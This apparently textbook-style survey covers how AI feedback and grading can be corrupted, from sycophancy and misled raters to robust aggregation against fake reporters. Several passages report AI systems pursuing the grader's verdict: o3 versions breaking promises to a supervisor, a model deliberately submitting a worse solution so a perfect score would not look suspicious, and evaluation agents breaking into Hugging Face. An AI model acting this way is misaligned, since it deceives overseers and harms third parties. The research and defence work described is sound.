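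On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

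OpenAI's checks before the release relied partly on the same kind of evidence, since they included a small trial in which users seemed to like the new model. The automated tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. This is OpenAI's own account of its mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of the other changes.

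### Raters who can't check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained with RLHF can also mislead paid raters, whose job is to judge whether answers are right. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each result. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the stories and 18.3% for the programs. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell.

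A later review of the code makes these results much less convincing. In *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the reward model never saw the story, so it couldn't tell which answer was right. The model in training saw only the story's opening, which they estimate was too short to settle the question in about 88% of cases. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so persuasion was almost the only way to earn reward.

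Chandna and colleagues then repeated the story experiment with one of its two reward models. They used a newer language model, gave both models the full story and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose above 70%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as it had in the original experiment. The missing text explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but can't be the whole reason accuracy fell. They did not repeat the human study or the programming task, where about 35% of the problem descriptions had been cut short.

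Wen and colleagues replied that they left the text out deliberately, because real raters don't have time to read long documents. That fairly describes some rating work, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard RLHF and didn't mention the restriction. The experiment is best read as evidence about what happens when neither the model nor its judge can find out the truth. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how strongly ordinary RLHF brings it out.

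A grader that can be fooled can also teach a model to guess instead of saying "I don't know". In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a model earns 1 for a factual answer that the grader accepts, 0 for one that it rejects and 0.5 for "I don't know". Suppose the model is right about some topic 20% of the time but the grader accepts 70% of its answers. Guessing then earns 0.7 on average, so the model learns to guess. If the grader had the correct answers, guessing would earn only 0.2 on average, which is less than the 0.5 for "I don't know".

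### Models that pursue the grader's verdict

A model can earn high rewards through habits that happened to work, without representing the grader (the program or model that scores it) at all. Another model can predict what the grader rewards and produce that. The two models may behave identically in training, but the second will change its behaviour if it comes to predict that the grader rewards something else.

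Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this difference as a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved while its abilities were being trained and that had no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

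| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke the promise about as often before it read any documents as when it believed the grader rewards completion. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to depend on what it thinks the grader will reward.

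In tests of coding style, the tendency to follow the grader also rose over training, on average across 14 sets of tasks. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the results changed much less. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. These results don't show how the released o3 would behave, because the o3 versions tested had no safety training.

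Reading a model's written reasoning is a simpler way to look for this. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gives a model requests from users who claim to be its graders. A second model records whether the reasoning mentions the claim, gives it as a reason to comply or says the request may be a test. This method can catch explicit cases, such as one that Højmark and colleagues cite from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. In that case, a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. But a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down, which is why Højmark and colleagues changed the beliefs and measured the behaviour.

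An agent's interest in its grader can also lead to serious harm outside a test. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

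Designs that remove the incentive to tamper don't fully solve this problem. They control which behaviour training reinforces, but a model that pursues the grader's verdict can earn the same rewards as one that pursues the intended task, so training doesn't favour either. Further training against bad behaviour may only teach the model more about what graders reward. Tests can also fail to distinguish the two kinds of model. When Højmark and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 examples in which users' preferences differed from a grader's, it treated the contrast as a test and wrote code in the style users preferred. It's hard to know whether it would have done the same if it hadn't suspected a test.

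## Combining many reports

A single reporter may be lying, mistaken or won over by the agent. The simplest defence is to combine reports from several reporters, hoping that most are right. How well this works depends on how many reports are false and whether honest reporters make the same mistakes.

### Mean, trimmed mean and median

Every report, however extreme, affects the mean. Two common alternatives limit the effect of extreme reports. A trimmed mean sorts the reports, drops a fixed share from each end and averages the rest. The median is the middle report, or the average of the middle two when the number of reports is even.

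In the earlier example, ten honest reporters score A at 0.8 and B at 0.5, and the fake accounts report 0 for A and 1 for B.

| Aggregation rule | Agent still learns A with | Agent learns B with |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 fakes | 4 fakes |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 20% from each end | 5 fakes | 6 fakes |
| Median | 9 fakes | 10 fakes |

Ten honest accounts each score A at 0.8 and B at 0.5, while an attacker's fake accounts score A at 0 and B at 1. With nine fakes, the medians are still 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. With a tenth, honest and fake scores are equal in number, so each median falls halfway between them, at 0.4 for A and 0.75 for B. The median gives every account the same weight, even if one person controls many of them, and the tenth fake account may cost the attacker no more than the first.

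An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push its estimate to any value. It is zero for the mean, the share dropped from each end for a trimmed mean, and one half for the median. Two fake reports can move the mean only a limited distance here because every report must be between 0 and 1.

An attacker who only wants to change the agent's choice may not need half the accounts, because honest reporters rarely agree exactly. Suppose 1,000 honest reporters give scores that scatter around 0.8 for action A and 0.5 for action B, with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 550 fakes, or 35% of all accounts, then put B's median ahead of A's, while 301 are enough to put B's mean ahead. If A is better by only 0.02, B comes out ahead with about 40 fakes under the median and 21 under the mean. So the median protects the agent well when one action is much better, but gives little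 protection when the two are close.

The median, like the mean, doesn't remove a bias that all the reporters share. It can also leave an honest minority with no influence, as the pessimistic median can. In the example where six reporters value A at 1.0 and B at 0.3, the medians are 1.0 and 0.3 whatever the other four report.

### More than twice as many vantage points

Everitt and colleagues prove that redundancy can be enough to recover the true reward. They let the agent see the rewards of other states as well as the one it is in. Their examples include learning values from stories, watching an expert, and getting an occasional careful evaluation from a person.

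Each state is now a vantage point, much like a reporter who scores many kinds of behaviour. At most *q* vantage points are corrupt, and these may show any rewards at all. The others show only correct ones. The theorem says that the agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- the agent can see the state's reward from a vantage point that the designers have made safe;
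- the agent can see it from more than 2*q* vantage points.

The second condition works because at most *q* of the observations are wrong, so more than *q* are right. The right ones all agree, so a majority vote gives the true reward. The median in the A/B example fails at the same point, since nine fakes among 19 accounts satisfy the condition but ten among 20 don't.

The paper illustrates the idea with two states whose rewards are each 0 or 1. At most one vantage point is corrupt. Each pair in the table lists the reward of state 1, then the reward of state 2.

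| Agent | Sees from state 1 | Sees from state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees both rewards from each state | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Sees only the reward of its own state | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

The first agent can conclude that the answer is (0, 1), because any other answer would mean that both vantage points were corrupt, which the assumption rules out. The second agent can exclude only (1, 0), because either of its two observations might be false.

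The general condition requires at least three vantage points when *q* is 1. The example has only two, but it works because they agree. If one showed (0, 1) and the other (1, 0), the agent would know that one of them was corrupt but not which.

When the conditions hold, the Bayesian agent's average regret per step falls to zero over time. The proof's limit on how long learning takes is very loose, because it lets the agent wander at random:

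$$4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^{3}$$

Here |*S*| is the number of states, |*A*| is the number of actions, and *D* is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, taking the quickest route. With ten states, four actions and a *D* of 5, the limit is about 21 billion steps.

Two assumptions matter more than the speed: correct observations have to match exactly, and the designers need a reliable limit on *q*. Everitt and colleagues consider these natural for faulty sensors but say that human misjudgements probably need others. When anyone can open an account, the attacker decides how large *q* is.

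### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A majority vote gives careful and careless reporters equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each reporter's accuracy without knowing any correct answers. For yes-or-no reports, a simple version has four steps.

1. Take the majority vote on each item as its provisional answer.
2. Estimate each reporter's accuracy *p* as the share of provisional answers that they match.
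3. Work out the answers again, this time giving each vote a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

The full method keeps a probability for each possible answer and allows a reporter to make some kinds of error more often than others.

A reporter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, enough to outvote five reporters who are right 60% of the time. One who is right only 10% of the time gets a weight of −2.2, so the method counts their votes toward the opposite answer, and a few consistent liars can therefore be quite useful.

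Suppose six of ten reporters reverse the truth on every item. Step 1 produces the wrong answers. Step 2 then rates the six liars as perfect and the four honest reporters as always wrong, so step 3 counts each honest vote as evidence for the opposite answer. More votes of the same kind can't reveal the mistake, because the recorded votes are exactly as probable if you flip every answer and change every accuracy from *p* to 1 − *p*. This is the mirror world again, and the method rules it out only by assuming that the majority is usually right.

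Ghasemi and Crowley tested the method in their ten-reporter simulation, varying the number of biased reporters. The method worked very well with two biased reporters, lost more true reward with four, and collapsed with six. With eight, it lost as much as plain averaging, although an algorithm that used independent checks still worked. Ghasemi and Crowley put the tipping point at 50% biased reporters, but they tested nothing between 40% and 60%, so their results show only that it lies somewhere in that range.

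In another test, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding lava. Eight of the ten reporters gave 10 points for a worthless "candy" square. The agent that learned from the median of the reports and the one that learned from the mean both went for the candy.

The method also assumes that each item has one right answer. If four of ten reporters disagree with the other six on most items because their tastes differ, the method will rate the four as inaccurate and count their honest votes for B as evidence for A.

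### When fakes make up half the participants

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested similar rules for combining model updates instead of rewards. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patient records. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' data and sends in the changes to the model's parameters. Fake participants can mislead such a system in much the same way as one that combines rewards.

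The study divided real hospital records among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Fake hospitals then joined and trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. The table gives the final model's AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Rule | 5 fakes (33%) | 10 fakes (50%) |
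|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Median | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Krum | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Krum picks the single update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. Like the trimmed mean and the median, it worked well when a third of the participants were fake. When half were fake, all three did worse than the ordinary mean because they gave even more influence than it did to the fakes, which Tertulino and colleagues describe as a coherent majority. This happened even though the researchers set up the trimmed mean and Krum with the true number of fakes, which a real defender wouldn't know.

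Fakes that sent random numbers did less harm when their updates differed from one another. When ten fakes all sent the same random update, taking the median produced a model no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50. When each fake added a lot of its own noise, the noise partly cancelled out and the model's AUC rose to 0.79.

Another rule, FoolsGold, gives little weight to participants whose updates resemble each other. It defeated identical fakes even when they made up 60% of participants. But when just five fakes added noise to their updates, those updates looked less alike than the honest hospitals' did, so FoolsGold shifted all the weight to the fakes and the AUC fell to 0.46. The same could happen with reports, since honest reporters who judge the same behaviour should agree.

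Checking identities worked better. A gate that admitted only verified hospitals kept the AUC at about 0.87 even when 60% of those trying to take part were fake. But the gate couldn't stop verified hospitals from lying. When the two largest reversed their own outcomes, the AUC averaged 0.41 over three runs and varied widely between runs. Using the median behind the gate raised it to 0.89. The gate keeps an attacker from creating a majority, and the median can then limit the effect of the few liars who get through.

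*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues at DGrid AI, 2026) comes closer to rewards based on reports. It studies a network where independent operators run language models. Small evaluator models score each answer, and the combined score helps set the operator's pay.

Before any attack, the median of five evaluators' scores correlated more strongly with a separate measure of quality (0.75) than the mean did (0.58). One evaluator tended to score good answers low, which pulled the mean down more than the median. The best single evaluator did as well as the median.

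The researchers then ran simulations in which 80% of the evaluators were malicious. Each answer received three scores.

| Attack | Change in pay, mean | Change in pay, median |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Occasional large changes in either direction | −2.2% | −0.8% |
| Lower every score | −52.1% | −57.2% |
| Raise every score | +39.3% | +44.9% |

The median helped when the false scores went in both directions, but it did slightly worse than the mean when they all went the same way. With four malicious evaluators out of five, false scores outnumber honest ones in any set of three. Tian and colleagues report identical results for the trimmed mean, but this is not extra evidence, because dropping the highest and lowest of three scores leaves the median.

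### Corrupted comparisons

Comparisons are harder to protect because people may judge each pair of answers only once, leaving no set of scores from which to take a median. Some methods look for choices that fit badly with the rest of the data. Ghasemi and Crowley mention R3M, which tries to separate corrupted from clean feedback by estimating which data points are outliers.

One way to do this with the Bradley-Terry model is to give each comparison *i* its own correction δᵢ and charge for using it. If *gᵢ* is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, training minimises

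$$\sum_i \Big[\ln\!\big(1 + e^{-(g_i + \delta_i)}\big) + c\,|\delta_i|\Big]$$

In ordinary training, a choice that the model gives probability *P* pulls on the scores with a strength of 1 − *P*, so the least likely choices pull hardest. The corrections limit this strength to *c*. With *c* at 0.6, a choice with a probability of 1% would pull with a strength of 0.6 instead of 0.99.

Suppose 1,000 people compare a correct answer with an absurd one, and 990 prefer the correct one. The score gap is about 4.6. If an attacker flips 100 of those 990 choices, ordinary training estimates a gap of 2.1, while the corrected version estimates 2.5. The correct answer still scores higher in both cases, but the correction recovers only a little of the lost gap.

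The correction method doesn't help at all when the choice is close and the attacker needs few flips. In the close choice between A and B, flipping 75 of 1,000 comparisons puts B ahead. The model then considers both choices about equally likely, so each vote pulls with a strength of about 0.5. This is below the limit, so the corrections stay at zero. A false vote for B looks the same as any of the 426 honest ones. If most of the votes on a subject come from the attacker, as they might for a newly founded company, the honest votes look like outliers.

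### Certificates against an attacker who adapts

An attacker can also watch the model change and choose each false report accordingly. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate limits on the damage such an attacker can do. In their setting, data arrive one point at a time, and each point is false with a fixed probability ε. The attacker knows everything that has happened so far and can pick any false value within an allowed range.

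Let θ be the learner's present estimate, *z* the attacker's next false value and θ′ the estimate after the next update. The attacker wants to make a loss ℓ(θ) as large as possible on average over time. For any function λ of the estimate,

$$\text{average loss} \;\leq\; \max_{\theta,\,z}\; \Big\{\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] + \ell(\theta) - \lambda(\theta)\Big\}$$

The terms in λ don't affect the long-run average, because the λ(θ′) added at one step is the λ(θ) subtracted at the next. The defender can therefore choose the λ that gives the lowest limit.

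Suppose the learner keeps a running estimate of A's reward and moves it a small fraction η of the way towards each new report. Honest reports average 0.8, and 20% of reports are false. Let the loss be 0.8 − θ, the amount by which the estimate is too low. With λ(θ) = −θ/η, the formula reduces to 0.2 × (0.8 − *z*). This is largest when *z* is 0, so the attacker can lower the average estimate by at most 0.16, to 0.64. The same calculation shows that the average estimate for B can't rise above 0.60, so A stays ahead on average however the attacker times the false reports.

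This guarantee holds until about 23% of the reports are false, the same share at which the ordinary mean failed. The calculation also assumes that ε is fixed, although fake accounts could raise it, and that the average of the honest reports doesn't change. If people come to value A less, the certificate still limits the distance from their old opinion.

Bose and colleagues can compute their certificates only for estimating a mean and for linear models that sort data into two classes. They leave more complex learners to future work, so the method can't yet certify a neural reward model.

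### AI judges that make the same mistakes

AI judgements are cheap enough to make large panels of AI judges attractive. But a panel's size says little about how much evidence it provides. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is about as reliable as the mean of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With no correlation, this is *n*. However many judges the developers add, it can never exceed 1/ρ.

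*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. A panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Dawid-Skene estimation and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between 72.0% and 94%, even with the correct answers available. Dawid-Skene assumes that judges err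 independently, so it rates judges who share a mistake as accurate.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because the test includes, by design, sentences that people interpret differently. But Kohli found almost the same effective number, 2.0, when the judges chose between two answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 in a panel of ten judges (five small open models with two prompts each), which gives an effective size of 3.5. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of ten independent reports wrongly ranked B above A once in 2,500 times. With this correlation, the mean of ten reports would do so about once in 42 times, and the mean of an unlimited number would still do so about once in 100 times.

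More capable judges made fewer errors, but their errors were more correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the comparisons in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Using judges from different companies made little difference. The correlation between frontier models was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

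Judges may make the same errors because they share a base model. Two judges that Hossain and colleagues trained from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed, had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second one to the panel was worth about a tenth of an independent judge. But the evidence on model families is mixed, since judges from the same family shared more errors than others on one dataset and fewer on RewardBench.

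Similar training data could explain why models from different companies share errors, but nobody has isolated that cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also share errors with decision models, a different kind of judge. It lists shared training, overly literal reading and unstated conventions among the possible reasons, but its data can't show which are responsible.

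Mixing strong and weak judges adds independent evidence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, the panel's effective size on RewardBench rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On a set of safety comparisons, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and those three scored 68.0%. More independence therefore doesn't always make up for less accurate judges, and developers need some correct answers to find the right balance.

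The agent may also share its judges' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. A judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from another model. If an agent starts from a model similar to its judges, training can therefore reward their shared errors, and adding similar judges would mostly produce the same verdicts.

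## Weighting reporters by their record

A reputation rule gives each reporter a trust weight based on how good their past reports were. A median, by contrast, gives someone who has sent a thousand accurate reports no more influence than a new account. With a reputation rule, a few reliable reporters can outweigh many fake ones if good records are hard to forge.

### Agreement and outcomes

A weighting rule can score past reports against other reporters' reports or against later outcomes. The Dawid-Skene method relies on agreement between reporters, so it gives a lying majority the best records. Later outcomes can expose the lies, as long as the liars don't control those outcomes.

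*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) uses outcomes to weight the people who label answers for a language model. Each labeler starts with a weight of 1, and the scheme repeats four steps.

1. Each labeler sees *m* pairs of answers and reports, for each pair, the probability that the first answer is better.
2. The developer takes the weighted mean of the reports and trains the model on it.
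3. The developer releases the model and learns from customers which answer in each pair they prefer.
4. Each labeler loses some weight, and the least accurate lose the most:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(x_{ij} - p_j\big)^2\right)$$

Here *x* is labeler *i*'s report on pair *j*, and *p* is 1 if customers preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second. The constant α sets how heavily the scheme penalizes errors.

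Squaring the error penalizes exaggeration. A labeler who thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first answer has an expected squared error of 0.21 if they report 0.7. If they report 1 to gain more influence, the expected error rises to 0.30.

With ten labelers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.14. If six labelers reverse the truth on every pair and the other four are always right, the four outweigh the six after three rounds. Separating good labelers from mediocre ones takes much longer. After 100 rounds, a labeler with a mean squared error of 0.05 has about 19 times the weight of one who reports 0.5 for everything. At one round a week, a pace the paper mentions, 100 rounds would take almost two years.

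Hao and Duan prove that the scheme's total squared error exceeds that of the best single labeler by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average gap per round shrinks to zero. With a plain mean, the gap may never shrink because the weights never change. They also argue that a median leads labelers to converge on an arbitrary number that may not reflect anyone's belief, but this assumes that labelers want their own report to be the median, whatever its value. Their simulations support the result on the weighted scheme, but the labelers and customer preferences were randomly generated.

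The proof that honesty is a labeler's best strategy also assumes that labelers treat their own preference as the chance that customers will agree. A labeler who knows their taste is unusual would keep more weight by predicting customers' taste than by reporting their own. The scheme therefore rewards labelers for knowing what customers like, including flattery if customers like it. Developers can also set weights by spot checks, which the next section covers. Community Notes scores its raters on their past votes.

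### Spending a good record

This model assumes that labelers want weight for its own sake, but a reporter who wants to change what the agent learns will build up weight and then use it.

A labeler who lies about one pair in a round loses little weight under Hao and Duan's rule. If the round has 50 pairs, the lie adds at most 0.02 to the labeler's mean squared error and lowers their weight by about 0.3%. A labeler could be honest about 49 pairs and lie about the one that mentions their own product. Doing so in every round for 100 rounds would lower their weight by about a quarter.

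A record that counts many reports equally can't protect against a single important lie, because one lie hardly changes the record. Developers could penalize errors on important subjects more heavily, but they would have to know in advance which subjects an attacker cares about.

### Starting again under a new name

A reporter can also escape a bad record by opening a new account. In the A/B example, four fakes are enough to outweigh ten honest reporters and make the agent learn B. Suppose B turns out badly, the reputation rule cuts the fakes' weight to zero, and the agent goes back to A. The attacker then opens four new accounts. If new accounts get the same full weight as the honest reporters, the agent learns B again, and the attacker can repeat this each time the rule cuts the fakes' weight.

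Suppose instead that newcomers start with a weight of 0.05. With *n* established reporters at full weight, a true gap of Δ and a starting weight of *w*₀, the number of new fakes *f* has to satisfy

$$f > \frac{n\Delta}{w_0}$$

The attacker now needs 61 new accounts each time instead of four. The starting weight also limits how severely a rule can punish a reporter, because one whose weight falls below 0.05 can do better by opening a new account.

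Hao and Duan's model has a fixed group of labelers, so this problem doesn't arise, but a developer who added newcomers would have to choose their starting weight carefully, because weights in the scheme never rise. After 100 rounds, the best labeler, with an error of 0.05, would have a weight of about 0.49, and a newcomer who started at 1 would have about twice that labeler's influence.

A low starting weight also reduces the influence of honest newcomers, since it takes twenty of them to match one established reporter. This matters most when tastes change. Suppose the ten established reporters still prefer A by 0.3, while everyone who has joined since prefers B by 0.3. With equal weights, 11 newcomers would be enough for the agent to learn to favor B. At a weight of 0.05 each, it would take 201, and until then the agent would keep favoring A.

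Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, show that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when people can easily replace their names. In their model, people repeatedly meet strangers and decide whether to cooperate. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from people with good reputations until they earn good reputations themselves. This discourages people from changing their names, because they would have to go through the same treatment again. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation if the population is large and people sometimes behave badly by mistake.

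*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of lecture slides about the model, includes two ways to change the conditions, which are to charge for names or to commit people to the ones they have. A fee would let others trust newcomers immediately, but it would exclude people who can't afford it or expect to gain little from joining. Permanent names avoid that problem, but somebody has to make sure each person gets only one, and Douceur showed how hard that is without a central authority.

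### Letting reporters risk only what they have earned

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises the influence limiter, a rule that limits the damage from both attacks. Resnick and Sami had introduced it a year earlier for systems that recommend films, books or websites. Ratings for each item arrive one at a time and change the prediction of how much a particular user will like it.

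1. When the user later rates the item, the system works out how much each earlier rating reduced or increased the error of the prediction.
2. Each rater's credit is the total reduction in error so far, minus any increases.
3. On the next item, the system scales down the rater's influence until the most harm they could do is no more than their credit plus a small allowance, *c*/*n*.

The designer chooses *n*, the number of fakes to withstand, and *c*, the most damage they may do together. No rater can ever do more than *c*/*n* net damage, so *n* fakes can't do more than *c*. Unlike the median's protection, this guarantee holds whatever share of raters is honest, under what Resnick and Sami call mild assumptions about the attack.

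Suppose that *c* is 1 and *n* is 1,000, so each newcomer has an allowance of 0.001, and that the system measures squared error and predicts 50% before each of the newcomer's ratings. A newcomer who wants to raise the prediction to 80% can raise it only to 50.1%, because the squared error would then increase from 0.25 to 0.251 if the user disliked the item. If the user likes the item, the error falls by about 0.001, and the newcomer can risk about twice as much next time. After ten straight correct ratings, the newcomer can move the prediction to 80%.

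An attacker can earn credit in the same way and then use it to lie. The limiter ensures only that the attacker has first improved other predictions by nearly as much as the lie worsens this one. The attacker may still come out ahead, because the limiter weights all predictions equally, whether they are about a song that nobody cares about or a product that the attacker sells. The limiter also counts only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction, so a rating that later misleads the system about other items can do damage beyond the limit. Resnick and Sami leave this problem to future work.

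The small allowance wastes information from honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami prove that the amount discarded per honest rater is at most of the order of

$$\log\frac{n}{c}$$

As the example shows, the logarithm arises because the amount a reliable newcomer can risk roughly doubles with each correct rating. Withstanding a million fakes instead of a thousand requires a starting allowance a thousand times smaller, so the newcomer needs about 20 correct ratings instead of 10 to reach full influence.

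In the worst case, any rule with the same guarantee as the limiter has to discard an amount of information of the same order. The proof uses fakes that rate at random. Some of them will be right several times in a row by chance, so the system needs many ratings to tell them from people who know something. The amount of information that the rule has to discard grows without limit as *n* does. Resnick and Sami conclude that no useful recommender can withstand unlimited fakes. A developer who uses the limiter therefore still needs to restrict the number of accounts.

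The limiter judges raters by the later ratings of the user who receives the recommendation, so it doesn't need one correct answer for everyone. Two users with opposite tastes can give credit to different raters. But people rarely try things that a system advises against, so if a rater unfairly lowers a prediction, the user may never give the rating that would show the mistake.

### Fakes who vouch for each other

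When no later outcome is available to check reports against, a system can let its members rate or vouch for one another and calculate reputations from the pattern of these links. An attacker can then create fake members that praise each other.

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation rule can resist an attacker who opens fake accounts. A rule is symmetric if a member's reputation depends only on the pattern of links between members, not on their names. Suppose ten honest reporters have vouched for one another, and an attacker opens ten accounts that vouch for one another in the same pattern. A symmetric rule must give each fake the same reputation as the honest reporter in the matching position. One of the fakes therefore matches the best reputation in the network, even though no honest reporter has vouched for any of them.

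The remedy is to calculate trust from the position of a particular member. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which such rules, including those based on flow, are safe from fakes. In a flow-based rule, trust starts from a chosen member and passes along links that can each carry only a limited amount.

Suppose a developer starts from the ten honest reporters, and one of them carelessly vouches for an outsider through a link with a capacity of 0.5. The outsider creates 1,000 fakes with unlimited links between them. No fake can get more than 0.5, because all its trust has to come through that one link. If these scores serve as voting weights, the developer also has to calculate the flow to all the accounts together. Otherwise, each of the 1,000 fakes could receive 0.5, for a combined weight of 500.

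Flow-based rules need someone to choose a starting point, and different starting points can give the same reporter different reputations. Newcomers also get no trust until an accepted member vouches for them.

### Ratings in a registry of AI agents

ERC-8004, a protocol for AI agents that do business with strangers, has a public rating system that lacks these protections. It keeps a list of agents and lets almost any account rate them. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026, and then on BNB Smart Chain and Base. The ratings are meant for choosing agents, but a developer who used them as rewards to train an agent would be relying on the same reports.

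Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all the activity up to 13 May 2026, about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings. The protocol stops owners from rating their own agents from their registered accounts, but an owner can send a little money to a new account and rate the agent from there.

Xiong and colleagues used that first payment to look for fakes. For each reviewer, they found the account that first sent it money and traced the chain of first payments back to its origin. They flagged reviewers whose chains led to the same origin.

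| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Ratings flagged | Rated agents with no ratings left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

A common source of money doesn't prove that one party controls the accounts. Unrelated people could share a source if they used the same exchange or the same company paid them to get started. But the accounts in the largest groups also behaved alike, moving through long lists of agents and reusing the same scores and labels. Xiong and colleagues consider this more consistent with automation than with independent reviews. Their method could also miss an attacker who funded each account from a different source.

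After the researchers removed the flagged ratings, most agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base had none left, so the researchers could not calculate a corrected score for them. A median would not help these agents either, because all their ratings were flagged. Among agents that kept some ratings, the flagged ratings had raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

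Manipulation cost very little. Submitting a rating cost a median of about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.3 cents on Base, and one top rating could lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100. The protocol's built-in summary is a plain mean that accepts numbers far outside the 0–100 range. A single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to zero, even though it had 1,552 ratings.

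Few ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made a payment of the kind that agents usually accept.

The protocol's designers deliberately left scoring and protection against fakes to other services, but Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems the designers expected had not yet appeared. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a real transaction with every rating and limiting the combined influence of accounts funded from the same source. The study doesn't show that anyone lost money because of false ratings. The amounts at stake were small, with a median of 70 cents in traceable payments per agent on Base.

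### Using payments as reports

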